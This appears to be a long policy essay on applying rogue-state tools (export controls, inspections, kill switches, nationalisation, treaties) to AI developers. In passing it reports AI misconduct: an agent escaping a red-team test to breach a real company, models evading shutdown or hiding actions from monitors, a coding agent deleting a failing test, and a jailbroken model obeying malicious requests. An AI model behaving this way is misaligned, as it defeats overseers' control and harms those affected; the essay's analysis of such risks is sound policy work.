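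If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign employee in California, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to the employee's home country. US permanent residents do not count as foreign for this purpose.

These powers all concern foreign places or foreign people. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) cites the Act's authority over exports, reexports and "transfers (in-country)". The last term means a change of user or use within a foreign country, not in the United States. Suppose a company in Texas buys chips, installs them in a local data centre and has American staff train a model there. However dangerous the model is, the company has exported nothing and needs no licence. The government could make training harder by requiring licences for foreign researchers, but a company could keep training without those researchers.

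US export rules help American developers get chips. To sell certain chips to China under the January 2026 rule, an exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order. This condition protects the chip supplies of OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas sanctions on North Korea were meant to leave its weapons programme short of supplies.

### Chip sales to China

BIS began restricting China's access to advanced AI chips in October 2022. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, according to JD Supra. A January 2026 rule then moved the H200 and weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment.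 More powerful chips still face a presumption of denial. In July 2026 the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that only a "trivial" number of H200s had gone to China under licence, according to *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* in the AI newsletter Transformer.

Chinese companies could also rent computing power. Data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand bought American chips and sold time on them to customers in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that a 2023 rule barred exports to other countries "for an entity" based in China, but did not expressly address whether this covered rented computing. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026, as Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

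BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has restricted this trade since 19 November 2026. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in certain countries, including China, Iran and North Korea. The threshold equals the maximum output of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A data centre that already exceeds it has 90 days to get a licence. Suppliers must also ask who a data centre's customers are, and if the centre will not say, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about the prohibited use.

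The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that the chips will reach prohibited users. American companies operating in those five countries are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports.

The legal basis for restricting remote chip rentals is uncertain, because the Commerce Department used to treat cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now claims that the 2023 rule prohibited such rentals all along. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had supported a bill to extend the rules to remote access, and that the bill has not become law. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past arrangements "contestable".

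### Controls on model weights

The United States has written one export rule specifically for model weights, but has never enforced it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued it in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It required a licence to export to any country the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, BIS would have approved licences by default for a group of close allies and denied them by default for everyone else.

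The rule did not apply to models whose weights were already public. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that it also exempted closed models trained with less computing than it would take to match the best public one. The threshold would therefore have risen as public models improved. This made sense because restricting a model achieves little when anyone can download an equally capable one. But a company that needed a licence to send a closed model to a customer in India could have published the same model for the whole world, including North Korea, without one.

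In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and allied governments. The November 2026 rule removed it, and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists the weights control among the deleted provisions. No American rule now applies specifically to model weights, although the government can still impose a licence requirement by letter, as it did with Fable 5.

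### Verifying where chips are

An export licence restricts where a chip may go, but a smuggler can move it afterwards. Some proposals would therefore have chips report their location. A trusted server sends a random number to the chip, which signs it with a secret key and returns it. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within a thousandth of a second of the server sending the number must have come from a chip less than 150 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay a reply but not speed it up, so a chip in Beijing cannot appear to be next to a server in Singapore unless someone has extracted its key.

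The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require advanced chips to be fitted, before export, with a way of verifying their location. Transformer reported in July 2026 that the Senate was expected to include it in the annual defence bill, along with two other bills on exports to China. One of these, the AI Overwatch Act, had lost a provision that would have let Congress veto chip licences, and its removal annoyed Representative Gregory Meeks.

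Location checks are useful against smuggling, but they do not reveal who is renting a chip or what it is computing. They also would not help much with an American developer, because the government can already find the large data centres in Texas but lacks information about the models inside them.

### Denial aimed at foreign states and rogue actors

Most people who use nuclear comparisons to argue for export controls want to keep AI away from someone other than its American developers. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare AI chips to uranium, which states have tracked and controlled since the start of the nuclear age. They want governments to do the same with chips so that terrorists and other rogue actors cannot get them. They also want model weights to be better protected against theft and users' requests to be screened, much as companies that make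 DNA to order check for known pathogens.

Chip controls do the least against rogue actors such as terrorist groups, which don't need to train a frontier model if they can use someone else's. The Cambridge researcher Antonia Juelich interviewed more than two dozen former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, and learned that they had used AI chatbots to design bombs and plan attacks, according to Transformer. Protecting model weights and screening requests are more useful against such groups than tracking hardware, and both depend on the developer doing them well.

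Denial is a suitable policy toward a state that wants to train its own frontier models, and Anthropic proposes it for China. *2028*, a policy paper Anthropic published in May 2026, asks the US government to tighten chip controls on China and stop Chinese companies from copying American models through distillation. Anthropic thinks this could give the United States and its allies a lead of 12 to 24 months. The paper cites an analysis that Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, and says that executives at leading Chinese developers name the chip shortage as a main obstacle.

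The controls have had mixed results so far. Anthropic estimates that Chinese models are several months behind the best American ones, and attributes the small gap to talent, loopholes and distillation. Transformer wrote that the Chinese developer Moonshot had "almost certainly" used American chips to train Kimi K3, its strong July 2026 model. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in November that four Chinese companies had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow them to buy. If he is right, the controls have serious gaps. But the argument that controls would work without those gaps is hard to test, because its supporters can blame any Chinese success on a loophole.

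The United States also treats China as a customer as well as a rival, which it never did with North Korea's weapons programme. In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026), John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the November rule by saying that the best chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". Yet the administration he was praising had offered China the H200 for a 25% fee. According to BIS, Kessler argued that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

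### Restricting foreign access to a developer's models

The 2025 weights rule and the Fable 5 order restricted what developers could share with foreigners. They treated the developer like a company that stores explosives, which has something dangerous but is not the enemy. As the Fable order showed, a developer can keep using and improving a model it is not allowed to share.

Export controls on model weights have a sounder basis than controls on access to a model, because sending weights abroad is clearly a transfer and the developer cannot take them back.

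The November rule does little to strengthen the government's legal case for controlling access. It also concerns a service, but it regulates that service through controls on exported chips. When a data centre in Malaysia starts renting computing power to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change as a new transfer of the chips. This reasoning would not cover a foreigner using a model that runs in Virginia, because the chips there have never left the United States.

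Any such control is also useful only briefly, because public models catch up with the best closed ones on cyber tasks within months. That delay could still be valuable if defenders use it to repair software, but a government wastes part of it by cutting off allied defenders as well as attackers.

### Denying compute to developers at home

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez is the closest American counterpart to denying inputs to the developers themselves. It would ban building additional AI computing power in the United States, along with related exports, according to Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, a hostile opinion article. The bill's sponsors want to stop a race to eliminate jobs or to build an AI that "destroys the planet". Their argument doesn't require calling anyone a rogue, and they need a new law because export controls don't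 give the government the power to stop domestic construction.

In July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul of New York ordered a one-year halt to new data centres that use more than 50 megawatts. A developer can avoid a state ban by building in another state, but a national ban would prevent this.

Denying AI developers new computing capacity could work because they need ever more chips and electricity to train larger models. But a ban would leave existing data centres running. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could use theirs to train more models, and better methods would let them get more from the same chips. A start-up without a data centre would have to rent from companies that had one. The ban would therefore slow the whole industry while protecting the developers whose power its supporters worry about.

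Chips are also much harder than bomb materials to restrict without blocking ordinary uses. A centrifuge plant that enriches uranium to weapons grade has few other uses, but a data centre that trains a frontier model can also run a hospital's software. A ban on new AI computing power would block both uses. A narrower law could limit only very large training runs, but officials would then have to know what was running inside each data centre.

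The Free Beacon calls the bill "unilateral disarmament" and argues that it would let other countries overtake American companies. The export ban would partly prevent this, since most foreign developers also rely on American chips. If Huawei makes only a small fraction of what Nvidia does, China could not quickly replace the missing supply, but it might over several years, and the chips it already has would keep working. The objection is therefore stronger against a long ban than a short one.

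Free Beacon also argues that a country under constant cyberattack needs the best defences it can get. It reports that Chinese hackers have already used a program based on a public model against Taiwanese government websites. But American defenders could keep using their current models under a ban on construction. The ban would limit how many of those models could run at once and how quickly better ones arrived.

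### The consistency problem

Amodei compared selling chips to China with arming North Korea. The comparison works only if advanced chips let their owner build something about as dangerous as a nuclear weapon. His own company, Anthropic, uses enormous numbers of these chips to build the kind of AI he has in mind. If having this technology is dangerous in itself, the case for keeping it from China is also a case for restraining Anthropic.

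In its paper, Anthropic replies that the danger depends on who is in charge. It says the Chinese government already uses AI to censor speech, repress minorities and hack foreign companies, and could do so on a far greater scale with more powerful AI. Anthropic thinks responsibility for how AI develops "should rest with democratically elected governments, not authoritarian regimes".

Anthropic is subject to legislators and courts, which is a good reason not to treat it like North Korea. A democracy can also keep nuclear weapons and refuse to sell them to a dictator without being inconsistent.

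Anthropic is not a democratically elected government, and Daalder's point that companies may not own nuclear weapons applies to law-abiding companies too. The US government owns its nuclear warheads, even though private firms help build them. Amodei has described advanced AI as "a country of geniuses in a data center". The computer scientist Boaz Barak, quoted in Transformer, asks who rules this country, and whether it is the company that owns the data centre. If responsibility belongs to elected governments, as Anthropic says, that is an argument for public control of Anthropic.

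Anthropic accepts part of this conclusion, since it supports a law that would let the government block unsafe releases. Its refusal of Hegseth's contract term is also consistent with its position, because democratic law limits what a minister may demand and the company asked the courts to decide. Anthropic would be inconsistent if it wanted strict controls on Chinese developers but opposed binding rules for itself.

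Anthropic also cites poor safety practice, a reason unrelated to forms of government. It says only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. In an American government test, a model from DeepSeek complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Poor safety practice is a sensible reason to deny a developer powerful chips, but it applies in every country. After the break-ins of 2026, a government that applied this standard evenly would have to consider OpenAI and Anthropic too.

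### Protection for incumbents, and the pull of Chinese models

Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so the controls it recommends would also help its business. Nvidia, which wants to sell more chips in China, has the opposite interest. Neither fact shows whether the controls are wise, but the November rule shows how security policy can favour established companies. A Malaysian cloud company now needs a licence for advanced chips, while an American competitor can install the same chips in the same city without one. One defence of this exemption is that Washington has more power over American companies. But the exemption also gives business to the large cloud firms that rent computing power to frontier developers. Small suppliers will also find the checks on customers harder to afford.

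Governments can use export controls to reward allies as well as restrain adversaries. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) notes that BIS presumes approval for most advanced chips going to the United Arab Emirates. Transformer reports that the United States expanded the UAE's access after the UAE helped American forces in operations against Iran. Allies who see that access depends on such favours have a reason to look for other suppliers.

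China is offering itself as an alternative to American suppliers. In July, President Xi Jinping promoted Chinese open models at a conference in Shanghai and presented his country as a cooperative partner. In the same week, 29 countries, including Russia and Brazil, signed an agreement to create a World AI Cooperation Organization based in China. Some people in Washington worry that much of the world will build its software on Chinese models. But China may not keep publishing its best models, according to Transformer, because those that can hack well would endanger China too, and Reuters has reported that Beijing is considering restrictions. An ally that switches to Chinese models to escape American controls might then face Chinese restrictions.

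The risk of driving customers away is much greater for models than for chips. Customers who lose an American model can switch to a Chinese one the same day, but a country that cannot buy from Nvidia will struggle to get enough chips from Huawei, perhaps for some years.

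## What the comparison implies for domestic regulation

Export controls apply only to foreign places and people, so a US government that took the comparison seriously would need other tools against developers at home. If it treated them like Iraq or North Korea, it would send in inspectors, take away the dangerous capability, and take over any company that resisted. Members of Congress, campaigners and developers have proposed domestic versions of these steps. Most of the proposals resemble rules for nuclear plants, banks and weapons makers more than a policy for dealing with enemies.

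### Inspectors inside the company

The most complete plan for permanent inspection is *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026), a policy outline. Teams of federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, with full access to their facilities and models. They would review safeguards while a company was still building a model.

The examiners would apply a common hazard scale, like the biosafety levels that set a laboratory's precautions for a given germ. Standards, energy, defence, intelligence and health agencies would publish the scale within six months. It would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and each level would require specific safeguards.

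Six months looks optimistic because nobody has agreed how to measure loss of control or how far AI has begun to improve itself, so an examiner would have no firm standard to check a model against. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, found a similar difficulty in the federal law that OpenAI proposed in June. Tests of hacking ability are further along, and the scale could start with those. The outline is also vague about enforcement. It describes penalties for companies that hide serious risks in military and intelligence AI, but not what would happen if an examiner found weak safeguards on a commercial model.

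Two developers have voluntarily promised something similar. ANI reported in September 2026 that Amodei had committed Anthropic to embedded outside evaluators and that Altman had pledged the same for OpenAI. On 30 November Amodei asked Congress to require evaluators with "employee-like access", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Until Congress does so, no statute stops either company from ending the arrangement or limiting what its evaluators see.

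The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House Accord of 29 September, which is less demanding. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord's measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, as largely voluntary.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would make inspection compulsory but leave it to private organisations. The largest developers would each have to hire a verifier licensed by a federal official and give that verifier unredacted information, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the thresholds for this top tier at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years, which roughly five companies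 meet.

A verifier that a developer hires has a reason to keep its client happy. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a campaign group, therefore wants government examiners to do the verification at first. Its *Frontier AI Framework* (2026) would let accredited private verifiers join only once their market was robust enough to resist capture by the companies they check. Khan adds that with only about five leading developers, using government assessors could be faster and more independent than building a private industry from scratch. But the government is short of specialists, whom developers can pay far more.

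The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would require a developer to let the National Security Agency examine a model before release. The agency already has technical specialists with security clearances. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and that the developer could release the model if the government missed its deadline.

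The table shows where these plans stood in early December 2026.

| Plan | Who it covers | Who inspects | Sanction | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Companies that signed | Internal and outside auditors | None in law | In effect, voluntary |
| Embedded-evaluator pledges | Anthropic and OpenAI | Outside evaluators | None in law | Pledged in September |
| FRONTIER Act | Roughly five companies for continuous checks; more for reporting | Licensed private verifiers | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Trahan is rewriting it |
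| American AI Security Act | Models that the Commerce Department would define | National Security Agency | Release generally depends on following the agency's recommendations | In committee |
| November framework | Developers of the most advanced models | Federal examiners | Civil liability, for defence AI | Outline only |

### Power to shut a model down

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill on 23 July that would let the Secretary of Homeland Security switch off an AI model. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would cover a system if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at cloud prices, but only if the company offers such technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

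These companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model, cut off its users or suspend particular accounts. They would have 15 days to report a "covered incident", which includes interference with a shutdown, unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage, and a model hiding its actions from a monitor. It also includes any "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

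Once the Secretary determines that such an incident has occurred, the Secretary may order any proportionate response, from suspending a few accounts to a full shutdown, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The company must obey while it appeals. It has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and 60 days to go to the D.C. Circuit. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day.

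A shutdown order is much milder than disarmament. Resolution 687 required Iraq to destroy its weapons, whereas a company under such an order would have to preserve the model's weights, partly so that investigators could study them. The company could run the model again if the government lifted the order. Grounding an aircraft after a crash is a closer comparison.

The bill might not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face. It excludes incidents that occur in "red-teaming or other structured testing", meaning deliberate attempts to find a model's flaws. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began in such a test of an unreleased OpenAI model. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its role, but a draft is dated 13 July, three days before anyone announced the attack, which may explain why the bill's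 wording fits the attack so badly.

The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a "controlled environment", so a government lawyer could argue that an agent has left the test once it breaks into a real company. The lawyer could also argue that OpenAI's sales of other models bring its internal models under the law. Neither reading is certain. The bill requires the Secretary to rewrite the definitions of covered companies and systems each year, but doing so could settle only part of the question. Congress could settle all of it by covering internal models and any test in which an agent reaches an outsider's computer.

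Anthropic's draft bill would let the government act before an incident, but only against much larger dangers. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only if officials could foresee that it might soon cause over $1 billion in damage, or leave more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. If testers found that a model could design a plague, the government could stop its release under this draft, whereas the Kill Switch Act gives the Secretary no emergency power until an incident has occurred.

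Amodei has also proposed a temporary freeze, somewhat like the one North Korea accepted in 1994. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor, which would give researchers more time for safety tests, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). Anthropic said it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Unlike most rules, the freeze would apply to what a company does with a model before releasing it, so it would be hard to enforce without on-site inspectors. Cotra expects the fastest and most dangerous progress to happen during this period before release.

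Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further and permanently ban superintelligent AI. A ban would be closer to disarmament, although it would forbid future systems rather than eliminate existing ones. Amodei rejects a ban as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears authoritarian states would build the technology first.

The Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January, but Lieu will then join the leadership of a Democratic House and can reintroduce it.

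### Taking a company over

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats nationalisation as the far end of a gradual process. The government first demands information, then sets conditions on training and release, and then builds the company into military and intelligence work. The article expects an attempt at seizure only if those steps fail or a crisis occurs. Four things could speed up the process:

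- A model crosses a recognised threshold of danger, for example in hacking or biology.
- The government learns too late about a major training run or release.
- The armed forces come to depend on frontier models.
- China makes a breakthrough that threatens the American lead.

The Cairo Review article argues that the United States is more likely to treat developers like defence contractors than to own them. The developers would remain private, but would hold security clearances, report to the government and give it priority in a crisis. A draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization" of superintelligence, which the article cites as a sign of contingency planning. President Trump has shown interest in public stakes in the leading developers, and the government already owns part of the chipmaker Intel. A minority stake would give the government a share of the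 profits, but not necessarily any control over what a company trains.

The security writer Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders make a case for nationalisation that has little to do with danger in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. They argue that frontier models are expensive to train, lose their value within months and face free competitors. In their view, if investors conclude that OpenAI and Anthropic can never make enough money, the government should take over the companies and keep their products available. Research would move into something like the national laboratories, supervised by Congress, and the data centres would operate like a public water or electricity utility, with regulated prices.

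Schneier and Sanders's plan avoids the expense of seizing a successful company, because a failed one would be cheap to buy. But they would pay researchers on civil service terms and let those who objected go elsewhere. Many of the best might leave if Google were still paying private-sector salaries. The Cairo Review similarly argues that a nationalised developer in China could fall behind by losing its researchers.

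The essay's condition had not been met by December. Anthropic's shares had begun trading on the Nasdaq in November, and OpenAI was still raising money from investors. The essay also gives little support to the comparison with rogue states, since it recommends saving the companies because they are useful.

### Nuclear plants, banks and defence contractors

The November framework borrows from the regulation of three kinds of dangerous but lawful business. Each set of rules is a possible model for regulating AI developers, but the three rest on different assumptions about how far to trust a company, what to keep secret and how to prepare for failure.

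A nuclear plant operator needs a licence before it starts the reactor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, keeps resident inspectors at every operating plant. The system is designed for a company that wants to avoid an accident but may put off an expensive repair. The commission publishes most of its inspection findings but withholds details that would help a saboteur. The aim is to prevent failure altogether, because nobody can reverse a meltdown.

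Resident inspectors can still miss things. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through more than 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid while inspectors were stationed at the site. Only a thin inner lining was left to hold in the pressure. The owner later accepted that employees had misled the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and paid $28 million to settle a criminal case. Embedded AI examiners would need their own access to a company's records, since a manager's summary might leave out the worst problem.

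Large banks also have examiners who work in their offices all year, on the assumption that managers may take risks whose costs fall on depositors and taxpayers. Examiners' findings are confidential because news of a weakness could make customers withdraw their money and cause the bank to fail. Regulators also expect some banks to fail, so they insure deposits and can close a bank on a Friday and give customers access to their insured money on Monday.

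Confidentiality might make AI developers more candid with examiners, but it can also let a known problem continue without public pressure. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve's review of its own supervision found that supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. The banking model's approach to failure is also a poor guide for AI, because regulators can sell a failed bank's loans over a weekend but cannot recover model weights that thieves have copied.

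The government is both a defence contractor's customer and its inspector. The Pentagon stations staff in weapons factories to monitor production, vets the people who handle secrets and tests weapons before troops use them. Much of this is classified. When a weapon fails, a 1988 Supreme Court decision can protect the maker from lawsuits if the government approved precise specifications, the product met them, and the maker warned of any dangers known to it but not to the government. The November framework argues that protections designed for traditional weapons can shield AI companies even from liability for risks they should have foreseen. It would require contractors to disclose known risks and could hold them liable for concealment.

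The contractor model suits Claude on a classified network, where the government is the customer, but not ChatGPT in a school. A customer also has reasons to want a product quickly and with few restrictions. In the dispute with Anthropic, the Department of War wanted restrictions removed, so it would be a questionable judge of whether a model had enough.

A combination of reactor inspection and bank supervision looks best for frontier developers. The record of 2026 suggests negligence more than hostility, and negligence is what nuclear inspectors look for. Because frontier models change much faster than reactors, examiners would also need the continuous view of the business that bank supervisors have. Both approaches assume a company that obeys the law, whereas inspectors in Iraq had to deal with a government that might turn them away.

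### Effects on disclosure and location

Treating developers as adversaries could make them less candid. Australia learned of the Medicare breach because OpenAI reported it by email, and an executive admitted that perhaps nobody else would have found it. If the email could have led to a large fine or a shutdown order, the company might have waited longer to send it or worded it more guardedly.

Supporters of binding rules reply that voluntary disclosure came late anyway. OpenAI told Australia about the breach 29 days after recording it, even though it faced no fine under American law for disclosing it. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, ARI (2026) and other groups complained that AI companies had not been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models, and argued that companies disclose only what they choose to when transparency is voluntary.

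The reply shows that a friendly approach did not produce prompt reports, but it does not show that penalties would. Their effect depends largely on what the government punishes. A fine for late reporting gives a company that already knows about an incident a reason to report it promptly, but a fine for the incident itself could make a company search less carefully, because it cannot report incidents it has not found. Punishing OpenAI for everything it found in its costly search of old records would discourage other companies from searching theirs.

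American aviation encourages pilots to report their errors by shielding them from some penalties. Since the 1970s, pilots have been able to report to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the information. A pilot who reports within ten days generally escapes a penalty for an unintentional violation, though not for a crime or an accident. Anonymity would be harder to preserve in AI, where a few large companies commit most of the errors. But regulators could still treat prompt reports leniently and require companies to search their records.

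The Kill Switch Act does some of this. The Secretary must consider voluntary disclosure when setting a fine, a company can avoid a violation by correcting a minor fault within 30 days, and information it submits is exempt from public records requests. But an incident report could also give the Secretary grounds for a shutdown, which may worry a company far more than a fine. Moran has introduced a separate AI Incident Reporting Act that focuses on reporting. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), an opinion article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes a seven-day deadline for reporting dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department, which would have 48 hours to inform Congress of the most serious ones.

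Resident examiners would make the government less dependent on developers to report their own problems, because the examiners could read the logs themselves. However, staff might then put fewer doubts in writing.

The other half of the objection is that strict rules would drive AI work abroad. Moving would be hard for a frontier developer, which needs enormous data centres, scarce researchers and American customers. Europe, the obvious alternative, already has stricter rules. Congress could also apply its rules to any company that sells models in the United States, wherever it trains them. The leading companies also don't speak as if regulation would make them leave. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that OpenAI asked Congress in September for mandatory testing, independent assessment and incident reporting.

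That request is weaker evidence than it looks, because companies may welcome rules they helped to write. Khan notes that under OpenAI's June proposal, government testers would have to evaluate a model before release but could not block it, and the company could release it if the testers ran out of time. Anthropic's proposal from the same month would let the government block or withdraw a model that failed.

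Customers are more likely than developers to leave. The Cairo Review argues that Washington's improvised interventions make Chinese open models more appealing, which is an argument for predictable rules. A foreign hospital could plan around a known safety test more easily than around a letter like the one that stopped Fable 5.

### Power in the president's hands

Each of the stronger proposals would give more power to the executive branch, which has already used its existing powers against a company that refused a contract term. Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security would decide whether an incident had occurred, choose the response and rule on the first appeal. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the appeal would fail. The Act's definition of loss of control is also broad. A coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program could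 meet it, because the agent is pursuing a goal its operator did not intend. An official who wanted to pressure a developer could probably find such an incident, although the response would still have to be proportionate.

The bill does contain some checks, since the Secretary must report every order to Congress and a court can review it. Anthropic's draft has stricter ones. It would require a judge's approval in advance and bar every other federal agency from suspending a model. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that rule after its experiences in February and June. A judge's approval could also come too late if an agent were attacking a power grid. Congress could keep judicial review and avoid the delay by allowing an immediate order that expires after a few days unless a judge confirms it. Federal courts already issue emergency restraining orders on similar terms.

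Secrecy makes abuse harder to detect. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders who do not know what such a framework requires cannot easily tell whether officials apply it evenly. Examiners inside every developer would add to the problem, because they would know what each company could do and the public would not. The November framework would limit examiners to national security and keep them out of content moderation and business decisions, but it proposes no independent body to enforce that limit.

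An independent commission might help, although its members would need protection from dismissal. President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in June 2025. Nationalisation would remove even the company's ability to refuse government demands, and it could make an AI-enabled coup easier for someone who already led the government. Schneier and Sanders expect democratic oversight to guide a public AI agency, but one reader of their essay replied that the current administration would use the agency for authoritarian control.

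Congress could limit the president only by passing a law, which he could veto. Wiblin calculates in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that overriding him would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. After November's elections the Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 259 representatives (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so they would need many Republican votes. Wiblin sees signs that kill switches and mandatory incident reports might win that much support. A president may also be more willing to sign a bill that lets his own officials order a shutdown than one that makes them ask a judge first.

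## What the comparison implies for agreements between states

Congress can regulate OpenAI but not DeepSeek, and fear of Chinese competition is one of the US government's main reasons for not slowing American companies down. Some writers therefore want states to make binding agreements with one another. OpenAI cannot sign a treaty, so an agreement would have to bind the company through US law.

### Treaties that reach companies

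The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 shows how a treaty between states can reach private companies. Member governments must forbid everyone under their jurisdiction to make chemical weapons, and must declare the plants that handle certain chemicals, including privately owned ones. International inspectors then visit plants to check the declarations. In the United States, officials can seek a search warrant if an owner refuses entry. But the American law implementing the convention also lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. A similar exception in an AI treaty could block many inspections, because companies that sell chatbots to the public also supply models to the Pentagon.

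Under an AI treaty of this kind, each government would license and inspect its own developers, and outsiders would verify that it did so. Proposals differ on what the outsiders would check. In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international body that would certify whole countries, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization reviews how well each country supervises its airlines. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, prefers a body that monitors companies and data centres and might inspect them itself, though he calls the difference a matter of degree. Certifying countries is less intrusive, but a country with excellent rules could still miss a secret training run.

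### Belfield's chip agreement

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, starts with domestic law. A developer would first have to notify its government of any very large training run. Later it might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like those nuclear plant operators prepare. Eventually it might need a regulator's approval before starting the run. A company that refused to cooperate could not buy enough advanced chips to train a frontier model.

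An International AI Agency would turn these national rules into common standards and monitor whether countries followed them. It would also promote research and help poorer countries use AI. This double role is modelled on that of the IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency, and would give states more reason to join.

Much of the monitoring could be remote. An auditor would send a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips in a data centre that was supposed to have spare capacity. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use but not what it was computing. Visits to data centres would come last, and inspectors could check only a random sample of chips for tampering. Belfield wants to protect trade secrets because American drug companies, fearing that inspectors would learn theirs, lobbied in the 1990s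 against inspections under the treaty banning biological weapons.

The plan relies on the Secure Chips Agreement for enforcement. Belfield models it on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids members to export nuclear material to states without nuclear weapons unless it will be under IAEA safeguards. Members of the chip agreement would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to states that the new agency had found compliant. This would stop a developer from escaping regulation by moving to a country with lax rules, which Belfield calls a "compute haven" by analogy with a tax haven. Such a country could not rely on stockpiled chips for long, because chips become outdated within a few years.

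A registry of chip sales would cover few firms and chips. Belfield thinks it could begin with reports from six companies, including Nvidia and its Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC. He and his co-authors estimated that the relevant chips make up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. Future chips could also be made to slow down or stop without a regularly renewed electronic certificate, so a smuggled chip would become useless once its certificate expired.

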